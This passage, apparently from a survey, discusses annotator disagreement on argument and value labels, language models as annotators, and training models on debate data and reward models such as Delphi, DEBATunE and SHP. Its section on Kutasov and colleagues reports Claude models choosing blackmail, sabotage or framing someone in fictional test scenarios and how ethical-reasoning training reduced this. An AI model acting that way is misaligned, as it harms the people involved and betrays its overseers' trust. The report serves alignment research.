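A second annotator, a doctoral student who had practised on ten arguments, labelled the debates on masks, vaccines and cannibalism, which make up about 13 percent of the dataset. Kappa between the two annotators was 0.523. If these debates had the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, they agreed on about 59 percent of the arguments.

Some of the disagreement comes from overlapping classes. In one argument against banning abortion, the writer says the war on drugs shows why prohibition doesn't work. This is both an analogy between drugs and abortion and an example supporting a general claim about prohibition, so two careful people can label it differently without either being wrong. Kialo's short format adds to the difficulty, because in 52 percent of the claims the writer left the conclusion unstated and the annotator had to supply it.

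Moral foundations theory, popularised by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to Kiesel and colleagues, Kobbe and others had earlier found low agreement among people labelling arguments this way, and attributed it to the vagueness of the foundations. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), five language models rated texts on each foundation and agreed more about care than about purity. The paper reports that people also have difficulty with the foundations on which the models agreed least.

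Annotators agree least about an argument's quality. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs, a dataset of 30,497 short arguments, each labeled by ten people. The annotators marked each argument as pro or con and said whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, regardless of their own view of the topic. The average kappa was 0.83 for stance but only 0.12 for quality.

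Carelessness can't explain most of that gap, because the same people answered both questions about the same arguments. The researchers also chose 600 workers with good records and removed anyone who failed more than a fifth of the hidden test questions about stance. People evidently have different standards for recommending an argument to a friend.

| What people labelled | Dataset | Labels per argument or text | Options | Agreement |
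|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs | 10 | Pro or con | kappa 0.83 |
| Main value | *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | 2 | 10 values | kappa 0.58 |
| Type of argument | EthiX | 2, for 13 percent of arguments | 8 classes | kappa 0.52 |
| All values it appeals to | Webis-ArgValues-22 | At least 3 | Yes or no for 54 values | alpha 0.49 |
| Quality | IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs | 10 | Yes or no | kappa 0.12 |

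These figures come from different texts, annotators and formulas, so small differences between them mean little. But the figures for stance and quality differ widely, and both come from the same study.

An average of ten unreliable judgments can still be informative. Gretz and colleagues randomly split the ten labels for each argument into two groups of five and calculated a score from each group. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.42. By a standard formula for combining judgments, scores from two groups of ten would correlate at about 2 × 0.42 / (1 + 0.42), or 0.59.

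The score is the share of annotators who said yes, with each annotator weighted by their average agreement with the others. The researchers tested it by asking new judges which of two arguments was better, leaving out pairs on which the judges were too divided. The judges preferred the higher-scoring argument 66 percent of the time when the scores were within 0.25 of each other, and 90 percent of the time when the gap was between 0.5 and 0.75. A developer could use the scores to filter out very weak arguments, but a difference between 0.7 and 0.8 is only weak evidence that one argument is better.

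### Expert ratings of philosophical arguments

Experts who take their time might agree more. Cooper and colleagues had six people rate critiques of philosophical and political positions on seven scales from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength is how far the critique refutes them. The other scales are correctness, clarity, dead weight (how much of the text is irrelevant), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and an overall score.

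The raters often couldn't agree on how to divide a critique's merit between centrality and strength. Suppose a critique shows that a voting system lacks some unimportant property. A rater who thinks it attacks the claim that the system has this property would give it low centrality but high strength, while a rater who thinks it attacks the whole system would give it high centrality but low strength. The researchers therefore compare only the product of the two scores. A product of 0.25 roughly means that someone who had found the position convincing should become a quarter less confident in it after reading the critique.

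Disagreement here is a weighted average of the differences between two people's scores, with half the weight on the overall score, so zero means identical ratings. Cooper and Oesterheld both rated 209 critiques, and their average disagreement was 0.139. Two other raters differed from Cooper by 0.151 and 0.159.

These figures aren't corrected for chance, so they can't go in the table above. Overall scores in the dataset average only a little over 0.3, so two raters who gave nearly everything a low score would differ little even if they hadn't read carefully. Four of the six raters also built the dataset, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

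### Is disagreement an error?

Merging labels makes sense if disagreement is mostly error. The workers who labelled values were in a hurry and sometimes confused one value with another, so keeping every answer would keep many mistakes. Weighting also seems to help. When Gretz and colleagues' weighted score and a simple average favoured different arguments, new judges sided with the weighted score in 59 percent of pairs. However, the judges came from the same selected group of workers, who had qualified partly by agreeing with others. A method would therefore do better on this test by matching common tastes, even if less common ones were equally reasonable.

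Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, argue for keeping the disagreement between annotators. They concede that some of it is error, but think several assessments of an argument can be valid, because people with different lives and values find different things convincing. A merged label removes valid minority opinions. It may also become outdated, since a minority opinion may later become the majority one.

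Both sides are partly right, depending on the question workers are asked. Marking a pro as a con is nearly always a mistake, but a worker who wouldn't recommend an argument to a friend may just want something different from a speech than other workers do.

Annotators who choose different value labels don't necessarily disagree about ethics, because they are labeling the values an argument appeals to, not the values they hold. One argument in Touché23-ValueEval is that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked this to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. They may have had the same values and the same opinion of multi-party systems, and differed only in how they completed a vague argument. Keeping both labels would preserve both readings of the text.

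It is probably best to publish every individual label along with the merged one, because nobody can recover individual answers from a merged label. Only 24 of the 103 argument-quality datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed include individual labels. In three datasets, annotators had been excluded for being inconsistent with their colleagues, which removes disagreement before anyone can study it.

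### Predicting where annotators will differ

If disagreement depends partly on the argument, a program might be able to predict it, which would help researchers decide where to collect more labels. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tested this kind of prediction on the individual labels from Touché23-ValueEval. They used only the four annotators, out of 39, with the most arguments in common, and the eight most frequent of the 20 value categories. They called an argument subjective for a value if the four annotators did not all give the same answer.

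Researchers tried two ways to predict which arguments annotators would label differently. The first trained models to imitate each annotator and flagged an argument when the models' predictions differed. Its F1 score was between 0.25 and 0.36, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. The second trained models directly on whether the annotators had differed, and its F1 score was between 0.65 and 0.71 with BERT and 0.80 with a version of Llama 3.1.

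The contrast may be smaller than it looks. For the direct approach, the researchers balanced the data by adding machine-made paraphrases of whichever kind of argument was rarer, which they couldn't do for the other approach. Random guessing has a precision roughly equal to the share of subjective arguments in the test data. Here it was 0.53, so the random score seems to come from balanced data, which makes it a poor benchmark for the approach that used the original mix. If the test data also contained paraphrases, the direct models may have partly learned to recognise the paraphrasing program's output.

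The definition of subjective also covers arguments where annotators disagree only by mistake. If all four annotators have the same view but each presses the wrong key 5 percent of the time, at least one will differ from the rest on about 19 percent of arguments (1 − 0.95⁴), and those arguments would count as subjective. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that their data mixes real differences with noise.

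The paper suggests that achievement is more subjective than universalism because it depends more on personal goals. But annotators used the achievement label nearly twice as often, which gave them more opportunities to differ. The paper's kappa figures, which correct for this, show only "fair" agreement on both values (usually a kappa between about 0.2 and 0.4). There were only four annotators, all from a Western background, so the results can't show whether the same arguments would divide a broader group.

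### How to tell error from a real difference

One way to separate slips from stable disagreement is to have the same people label the same arguments twice. If slips were the only cause of disagreement, two equally careful people would differ from each other about as often as each differs from their own earlier answers. Suppose Ann and Ben each change 10 of their 100 answers on a second reading, but differ from each other on 20. Roughly half of their disagreement reflects stable differences between them. The second reading should come long enough after the first that people don't remember their answers.

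On a test set of 52 critiques, Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's eventual average by 0.123 on average. After she double-checked most of them without seeing the other people's ratings, the difference fell to 0.077. She could consult language models' ratings while checking, but thought they helped much less than rereading. More than a third of the original difference therefore seems to have come from oversights.

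A consistent difference between annotators can still be a mistake, since someone who thinks humility means poverty will mislabel the same arguments every time. Researchers can also compare groups. For example, religious annotators may see appeals to faith in certain arguments about euthanasia where secular annotators don't. If new members of each group repeat the pattern on new arguments, random slips are a poor explanation. The difference should also be larger than the differences between randomly formed groups.

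Most existing datasets can't support this test because it requires information about the annotators. In the review by Romberg and colleagues, 45 datasets give none. Annotators' political views are available for three datasets and their religion for one. Kiesel and colleagues required workers to be in the United States but deliberately collected no other personal information. This protected the workers' privacy, but nobody can check whether conservatives and liberals labelled the arguments differently.

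The third method is to ask annotators to explain their answers and discuss them. Cooper and colleagues did this with the 52 critiques, in meetings totalling seven to eight hours, and told raters not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Each rater's scores differed from the final average by between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussions and by between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. Some convergence was inevitable because the average included each rater's own final scores. The discussions also showed that many large disagreements arose because people had interpreted a text differently or misjudged what proportion of its claims were true. In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct.

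Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that it's odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Three raters gave the critique overall scores between 0.70 and 0.78, but Cooper gave it 0.35, so the average of about 0.63 describes none of the four opinions well. The raters disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, and more careful reading is unlikely to settle that.

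### Language models as annotators

Language models can label arguments much more cheaply than people can, and in recent studies they often give the most common human answer. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), people and models judged the ethics of the same cases. Agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.85 between the leading models and the human majority, compared with 0.755 among the people themselves.

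This doesn't show that the models understand ethics better than the annotators do, because a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. Suppose three people and a model each give the standard answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time, and they make errors independently. Any two of the people will agree 82 percent of the time, but the model will agree with the majority of the three about 88 percent of the time, even though it is no more accurate than any one of them.

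The results for values are similar. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* uses labels that two models both chose as its reference. Individual human choices matched the reference 78.1 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 62.4 percent of the time. Both annotators matched the reference for 61.1 percent of texts, almost exactly the rate expected if they departed from it independently (0.781 × 0.781 = 0.61). If the models had badly misread a particular group of texts, both annotators would have rejected the same labels more often. The models therefore seem to have found the usual reading in most cases, although a sizeable minority of human choices differed from it.

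Models are less reliable at identifying why people judge as they do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* also compared the reasons people and models gave, and found that the two groups relied on different moral grounds even when they reached similar verdicts. This is a serious problem for value labels, which are supposed to record the reason behind an argument.

Using several models gives some protection against the peculiarities of any one of them. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* takes the median rating of its five models for this reason, and reports that human raters broadly agreed with the median. It also argues that the models are too varied to share a single bias. But in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, the leading models had a kappa of 0.815 with one another, higher than people had with one another, so a panel of models may contain less variety than an equally large panel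 of people. Developers therefore can't assume that differences between models will show how widely human readings vary.

In 2025, a gap between models and experts remained on harder judgments. Cooper and colleagues found that the ratings of GPT-5, the best model they tested, differed from Cooper's by 0.208, while Oesterheld's differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on critiques both men had rated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave an overall score of 0.9 to the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, though no human rater had scored that critique above 0.05. Newer models may do better, but a developer still needs some careful human ratings to find out.

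Models can label moral arguments consistently without labeling them accurately. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) had five people and several models decide whether texts used moral language to press a demand. The experts agreed with one another most. The models whose answers changed least when the researchers reworded the instructions were also the least accurate. Asking models to explain their answers made them agree more with one another but didn't make them more accurate overall.

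## Training models on debate data

Developers can train a model on debate text in four main ways. Each method scores the model on something different, so the flaws the model copies from an archive depend on the method.

| Route | What earns a better score | Flaw the model copies |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk text for pretraining | Predicting the next word of a post | The site's mix of users, topics and sides |
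| Examples to imitate | Reproducing a stored answer | Errors in the answers, and the outlook of whoever wrote them |
| Pairs of better and worse replies | Rating the preferred reply higher | Whatever wins votes besides quality |
| Text for models that each represent one community | Predicting that community's next word | The difference between a community and those members who post |

### Bulk text and community models

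In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model predicts the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. Training tries to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If 70 percent of posts that begin "Eating meat is" continue with "fine" and 30 percent with "wrong", the average loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

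This resembles distributional pluralism, except that the model matches the proportion of posts expressing each opinion rather than the proportion of people who hold it. A user who repeats an opinion in fifty threads therefore counts fifty times. Kialo's proportions are an even worse guide to how many people hold an opinion, because its rules remove repeats of popular arguments.

Later training changes how a model answers, but perhaps not in every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what pretraining text had led them to expect of an AI. When the researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts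 of words) of stories about well-behaved AIs before its chat training, it misbehaved less. The stories weren't debates, but similarly, if a chatbot's later training didn't cover a moral question, it might answer as a typical forum user would.

Developers can also train a separate model for each community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) uses Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, as a comparison. That system has six small models, each trained on a different collection of text, and another model that merges their comments into one answer. The separate models suit steerable pluralism because a user could ask for a particular one.

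A model of conservatives built from Debate.org would mostly represent young Americans who enjoyed arguing online and had filled in their profiles. Merging comments could also weaken unpopular views, just as GPT-4 weakened the views of same-sex marriage opponents when it rewrote their comments.

### Delphi and crowd moral judgments

The best-known attempt to teach a model ethics by imitation is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. Users typed in a situation and got a short verdict, such as good for helping a friend and bad for helping a friend spread fake news. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples that mostly pair a situation with a judgment (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021).

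The Norm Bank draws partly on Reddit, though it isn't itself a debate archive. Its largest source, Social Chemistry, took situations from two Reddit forums (AmITheAsshole and one for confessions), an advice column and a set of short stories. Paid workers then wrote rules about these situations, for example that it's rude to run the blender at 5 a.m. Delphi therefore learned the workers' judgments of Reddit users' problems, not the verdicts Reddit users had reached.

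The figure of 1.7 million also overstates how many judgments people made. About 87 percent of the examples come from the 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry. Jiang and colleagues produced an average of roughly five examples per rule by rephrasing the rules as questions, adding context or reversing them.

On examples it hadn't seen, Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3. But small changes in wording could reverse its verdicts. It labelled genocide wrong but "okay" if it creates jobs, and torturing a cat allowable if nobody sees it. It rated practising drums as fine at 12:15 p.m. but rude at 12:30. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as acknowledging that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

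The public quickly found other failures. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors also got it to make racist and sexist statements. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and soon after it required users to accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

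Jiang and colleagues also measured Delphi's bias. They paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups and checked whether Delphi agreed that each group has each right. It disagreed in 1.3 percent of cases overall, but in 6.1 percent of cases about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. When the researchers asked whether the groups should have these rights, the overall figure fell to 0.2 percent. Delphi may have interpreted some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world treats poor people, in which case its disagreement was partly accurate. The researchers then trained a second version, Delphi+, on 200,000 further answers that workers gave to the public's questions, many of them about race, gender and religion. This cut the overall disagreement to 0.7 percent.

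The main objection to Delphi is to its training method rather than to any particular mistake. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) writes the presumed training objective as maximising Σ log p(judgment | situation) over all the examples. Even a model that did this perfectly would only give the answers one would get by polling the people who supplied the data, without having learned a general sense of ethics.

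Jiang and colleagues largely accept this, and reply that they only meant to describe common moral beliefs. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, whose organisers can report that most people in a country condemn something without condemning it themselves. The comparison is weak, because a survey report includes the population and the percentages, while Delphi's users saw only "it's wrong." The researchers acknowledge the risk that people will treat such a system as a moral authority, and they oppose using it for real decisions.

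They also argue that no system can represent every viewpoint at once, so some must be left out. This is a better defence of a model that gives one verdict than of the decision to build one. Work on Delphi continued after the controversy, and the team published a journal version in Nature Machine Intelligence, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

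### Training a model to argue either side

Debates contain reasons as well as verdicts, so a model can also learn to produce arguments. *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary et al., 2022) describes a system that produces arguments that appeal to chosen moral foundations, such as care or loyalty. The paper concludes that moral framing has more effect when an argument challenges the audience's beliefs, but the study used only six judges, so this result is only suggestive.

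*Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced DEBATunE, a method that trains a model to defend whichever side the user chooses. In their example, a user with religious objections to mandatory organ donation asks for help arguing against it, but Vicuna, an open model of the time, tries to persuade the user that donation is good.

Li and colleagues collected 710 controversial topics and kept 80 for testing. For each side of a topic, ChatGPT wrote five one-sentence arguments. Two copies of ChatGPT then debated an argument, each criticising the other's case and revising its own. After two rounds, the copy defending the argument wrote a final statement. The model was trained to reproduce this statement by maximising log p(statement | topic, side, argument), an objective that doesn't reward recognising a bad argument.

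GPT-4 scored each response by estimating how much of it supported the topic, without knowing the assigned side. Vicuna kept to its assigned side 84.8 percent of the time, and DEBATunE's smaller model did so 96.9 percent of the time. Training on statements that ChatGPT wrote without debating gave 87.9 percent, so the debates helped.

However, a model can score well on this test without reasoning well. Alpaca, another early open model, gave the worst answers in the comparison but scored 91.0 percent, because it tended to repeat the argument it had received and add little.

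DEBATunE also had little effect on general tests. Li and colleagues trained Vicuna on statements for three arguments per side. Its score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, rose from 50.8 to 51.1, and its average over four standard tests fell from 57.9 to 57.8. They report improvements elsewhere, especially in following instructions, but none of the tests measures moral reasoning.

Since ChatGPT wrote all the statements, the model also copied ChatGPT's portrayal of what opponents of organ donation believe. Li and colleagues suggest collecting human statements from debate websites instead. This would bring in arguments that ChatGPT might not produce, but also the sites' imbalances. Even apparently neutral political text can affect a model trained on it, as the experiment with Wikipedia and Grokipedia showed.

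### Learning from upvoted replies

Developers can train a reward model to score replies and then train a chatbot to get high scores, instead of showing the chatbot what to write. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums for training reward models. ChangeMyView supplies 41,646 of the pairs, or 10.8 percent, making it the fourth-largest source after forums on engineering, cooking and baking.

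SHP pairs two comments on the same post only if the later one has the higher score, and it labels that one as preferred. This rule keeps an early comment from being preferred merely because more people saw it.

The usual loss for a reward model is:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

Here r is the reward model's score for a comment, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The loss is low when the model scores the preferred comment much higher than the other.

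In the ChangeMyView thread about speed limits, the reply with the courtroom quarrel didn't win the delta. If it came later than the reply that did, amused more readers, and ended with 40 points to the other's 12, SHP would label it as preferred.

If the reward model starts by giving both replies the same score, the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Training reduces the loss by raising the courtroom reply's score and lowering the other's. Once the gap is 2, the loss is 0.13. If the label had come from the delta instead, the loss at the same gap would be 2.13, and training would push the scores the opposite way. The replies are the same in both cases, so the label determines which features the model learns to score highly. From this pair, it learns to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes the courtroom reply, which may be its humour.

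SHP includes each comment's score and time of posting but not whether it won a delta, so even its ChangeMyView pairs lack the forum's own signal of persuasion. The loss also treats a score of 13 against 12 the same as 400 against 12. Stanford's documentation suggests that developers may want to keep only pairs where one comment has, say, at least twice the other's score. This removes near ties, but a reply can also win by a wide margin because it is funny.

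Other choices in how the dataset is built and used matter more for moral argument than for cooking. Every comment must have at least 2 points, so pairs exclude replies that readers disliked, even as the less preferred reply. The documentation also recommends shortening the original post when the whole input exceeds 512 tokens. Posts and replies on ChangeMyView are often long, so the reward model may have to score a rebuttal with only part of the original post as input.

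The single label per pair also hides minority preferences. If four-fifths of readers preferred one type of reply and each reader supplied a separate label, the loss would be lowest when the two replies' scores differed by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In SHP, every such pair can be labeled with the majority's choice, and the loss then keeps falling as the difference grows.

Training the chatbot can widen the difference further. The usual objective, as given by Fu and colleagues, is the average reward minus τ times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its original behaviour. If the chatbot originally chose the two types equally often and the reward gap is 1.39, the best policy picks the majority's type 80 percent of the time when τ is 1 and 94 percent when τ is 0.5. A chatbot can therefore lose most of a minority's preferred answers even if the reward model learned the original split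 perfectly.

SHP's creators trained two reward models, called SteamSHP, on SHP and Anthropic's data on which chatbot replies people find helpful. The larger one picked the preferred reply 72.8 percent of the time on test data. *SHP dataset* (Ethayarajh, Duan and colleagues, 2024) records that SHP has also been used to evaluate compositional preference models, which score several features of a reply separately and then combine the scores. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a successor with between 1 and 10 million pairs, adds material from the question-and-answer network StackExchange.

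SHP's creators intend the labels to reflect helpfulness, and warn that the preferred comment may be less factual and that visible scores influence later votes. The timing rule removes only the advantage of being early, so a late comment can still benefit from a few lucky votes.

### Rewarding a range of views

Fu and colleagues trained models for Overton pluralism, where one response presents many reasonable views instead of favouring a single answer. They used reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

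A response can get up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of the perspectives on a reference list that it includes. It can get up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the share of its own perspectives that are distinct, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. Suppose the list has six perspectives and a response has five. If four of them match different perspectives on the list and the fifth repeats one of those four, coverage is 4/6 and uniqueness is 4/5. Without the uniqueness reward, responses kept getting longer, because adding text was an easy way to raise coverage.

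The method worked well on questions from the same source as the training data. After training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 47.2 out of 100 for how well its responses expressed the listed perspectives. The untrained model scored 27.3 when instructed to give several views, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with similar instructions. On a separate test of social and political questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, slightly higher than the trained Qwen3-8B at 0.428. Training had raised Qwen3-8B's score on that test from 0.337, so it also helped on questions from outside the training dataset.

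Language models wrote the reference lists that Fu and colleagues call human perspectives. The lists come from ValuePrism, a dataset that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023). They selected 31,000 situations from questions the public had put to Delphi, and GPT-4 generated 218,000 values, rights and duties that might bear on them. When the situation is lying to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favour of it. People checked a sample of the output.

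Fu and colleagues then used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to identify near-duplicate perspectives, which they removed. More than half of the situations had at least one near-duplicate. Where only three or four perspectives remained, they used Qwen3-14B to generate more and bring the total to five. This added about 4,100 perspectives, which people reviewed and lightly edited.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-4's lists were good. All three annotators approved 91 percent of the items that Sorensen and colleagues had them check, and workers suggested a missing item only 0.35 percent of the time. A further 613 annotators came from varied backgrounds, and what they agreed with did not differ significantly between groups. But it's easier to approve a plausible list than to notice what it lacks, especially for a paid worker with many lists to check.

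Any gap in the lists carries over into training, because a model gets no coverage credit for a reasonable perspective that isn't listed. GPT-5.4 may have lost some points on the first test this way. Kialo's argument trees could supply human-written reference lists that are already mostly free of duplicates. These lists would also have gaps, but the gaps would depend on who uses Kialo rather than on which perspectives GPT-4 treated as relevant.

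### Moral reasoning or fluency

None of these results shows that training on debates makes a model better at moral reasoning. Delphi's accuracy measures agreement with workers, DEBATunE's score measures how well a response sticks to a given side, and coverage measures how many listed views a response mentions. The problem is common in this field. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments in selected scenarios.

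Training on debates might improve a model's reasoning, because debates show objections next to the claims they dispute. But a debater who has to defend a side gains nothing by admitting that an objection succeeds, and a model that imitates debaters may learn to hide weak points.

In a fair comparison, researchers would train three identical copies of a model, one on debates, another on the same claims and stances with the reasons removed, and a third on an equal amount of well-argued text about non-moral subjects. They would then test all three on new moral problems where arguing for a side doesn't help. For example, the model might have to find the bad premise in an argument for a conclusion it had just defended, or give the same verdict when a problem is reworded without changing the facts.

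If the first copy did better than the other two on these problems, the moral reasons in the debates would be the likely cause. If it only wrote better essays for an assigned side, the gain would be in fluency. People would need to grade at least some of the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, since a model judging the answers may score fluent text higher.

The closest evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who compared training on good actions alone with training on good actions and the reasons for them. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about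 3 percent.

Training on 3 million tokens of ethical advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model explains what to do and why. The test is different because the model itself has to act, so the improvement is unlikely to come from memorising similar cases.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training. The advice format alone did little, which suggests that training on unedited forum posts may not improve a model's ethics much.

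The experiment doesn't settle the question about reasoning, though. The researchers got responses with better reasons by giving extra instructions to the model that wrote them, and those instructions may have improved the responses in other ways. The tests also measure whether a model avoids acts that almost everybody condemns, which it could do without being able to weigh arguments about euthanasia.

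The advice is also less pluralistic than a debate archive. It reflects one company's constitution, while the archive contains opposing views that nobody has edited to fit a single outlook. A developer could combine the two by taking dilemmas and objections from debates and having people with different values write reasoned responses. This would cost more than copying a website, but the model would train on more than one way of reasoning carefully.

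### Permission to use the text

Being able to copy a debate doesn't give a developer the right to train a model on it. According to Stanford's documentation from March 2023, the SHP dataset was scraped from Reddit under its API terms, the rules for programs that access the site, without any separate agreement with the company. Under those terms, users owned their posts, and Reddit granted a revocable licence that covered copying and displaying them but didn't mention training.

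In 2023, Reddit changed its terms to require anyone training a model on posts to get permission from the rights holders. In 2024, it agreed to give Google and OpenAI access to its data. Older copies of Reddit data, such as SHP, are still easy to download, but SHP's creators disclaim responsibility for what others do with it.

The same caution applies to Kialo. Its users wrote the arguments, and researchers who crawl the site can't grant rights they don't hold. A developer therefore has to check Kialo's own terms, even if a corpus made from its debates has a permissive licence.

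## Tests built from the structure of debates

Researchers need to know the right answers in advance to grade a model automatically, and the structure of a debate platform supplies some of them. If Kialo users have posted two arguments against banning trophy hunting as separate entries, a researcher can treat them as distinct views. If a user has marked an argument as a con, the researcher can treat it as opposing the claim above it. The model is then given the text without this structure and has to work out which views are distinct and which side each argument takes.

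Tests built from a debate's structure don't require anyone to judge how good an argument is, the question on which annotators agree least. *ArgBench* (2026), a set of tests on argument tasks, found that open models were weak at rating quality too, and suggests one reason may be that quality often depends on the audience. But Kialo's users divided up their arguments to keep discussions tidy, and other divisions may be just as reasonable.

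### How PERSPECTRA turns debates into questions

The PERSPECTRA dataset by Nie and colleagues starts from 762 Kialo opinions (373 pros and 389 cons) on 100 topics, with 4 to 18 opinions per topic. Each opinion supports or opposes the topic itself, which avoids the problem that a pro deeper in an argument tree may be against the thesis.

For each topic, Nie and colleagues found the 20 most relevant Reddit threads and took up to 100 of the highest-scoring comments from each. Removing very short comments and those by moderators and bots left about 1,500 to 1,800 per topic. A program picked the five comments closest in meaning to each opinion. GPT-4o then used these comments to rewrite the opinion five times, producing 3,810 rewrites in all, which Nie and colleagues call expansions. Human checkers gave the best-matching comments an average of only 3.31 out of 5 for relevance to the topic, although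 they thought GPT-4o was good at ignoring irrelevant ones.

Nie and colleagues built three tasks from these texts, with 500 questions each. In opinion counting, a model counts the distinct opinions in a paragraph made of several expansions. In opinion matching, it matches one expansion to the Kialo opinion it was written from, choosing from the topic's full list. In the polarity check, it classifies a mixed paragraph by whether most of the texts in it are pro or con.

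One counting question combines eight expansions about schools and mental health. Four come from the opinion that schools push students to conform, and two from the opinion that schools can spot children at risk. Another comes from the opinion that school has become more stressful, and the last from the opinion that bullying is to blame rather than the school itself. That makes four distinct opinions, so the correct answer is 4, but a model that counts each new wording as a separate opinion would answer 8.

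Exact accuracy treats an answer of 5 as no better than 8, so the paper also reports the average error and a closeness score. For one question with a correct count of at least 1, closeness is:

1 / (1 + |answer − correct count| / correct count)

Here an answer of 5 scores 0.8 and an answer of 8 scores 0.5.

### How models and people scored

This table gives the human results and those of five of the twelve models:

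| | Count exactly right (%) | Closeness | Average counting error | Right side when matching (%) | Right opinion (%) | Majority side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44.0 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 94.3 | 90.6 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 81.2 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.0 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 81.6 | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 80.2 | 72.0 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.2 | 0.77 | 1.48 | 95.0 | 85.4 | 67.2 |
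| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 0.57 | 3.17 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 29.6 |

Nie and colleagues write that people beat every model by a clear margin on all three tasks. This is true of exact counts, of matching a text to the right opinion and of finding the majority side. But two models had a smaller average counting error than people, and one chose an opinion on the right side slightly more often. These differences are too small to show that the models were better, but they suggest that the best models had roughly caught up with people on those two measures.

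Llama-3.1-8B's results are probably a poor measure of its understanding. Guessing between two sides would give about 50 percent, so a score of 29.6 suggests that it often failed to reply with a single word, as required.

Humans lead most clearly on the majority side, where they score about 9 points higher than GPT-4o. According to the paper, this is because concessions mislead the models. For example, a text may admit that cannabis carries health risks and then argue that legalising it would end the black market. Of the 34 questions that every model got wrong, 20 had this structure. The explanation is plausible, but the figure would be stronger evidence if compared with the share of concessions in questions that models got right. GPT-4o scored highest among the models on this task, but it also wrote the texts, so familiarity with its own style may have helped.

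### Overlapping opinions

On the 47 counting questions that all twelve models failed, 71.5 percent of their answers were too high and 24.6 percent too low. Nie and colleagues conclude that models mistake differences in wording for differences in opinion. But people also got the count wrong 56 percent of the time, so errors in the answer key may explain some of the failures.

The answer key is the number of Kialo entries the texts came from, which can differ from the number of opinions they contain. In a debate on whether online video games are more enjoyable than board games, GPT-4o expanded the opinion that video games have additional features into a text that also mentioned rich storylines and convenience. Kialo lists the story and not having to leave your room as separate opinions. A counting question would therefore treat this text as one opinion, although a careful reader could find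 three. Nie and colleagues discuss this overlap as a source of matching errors, but it should affect counting too.

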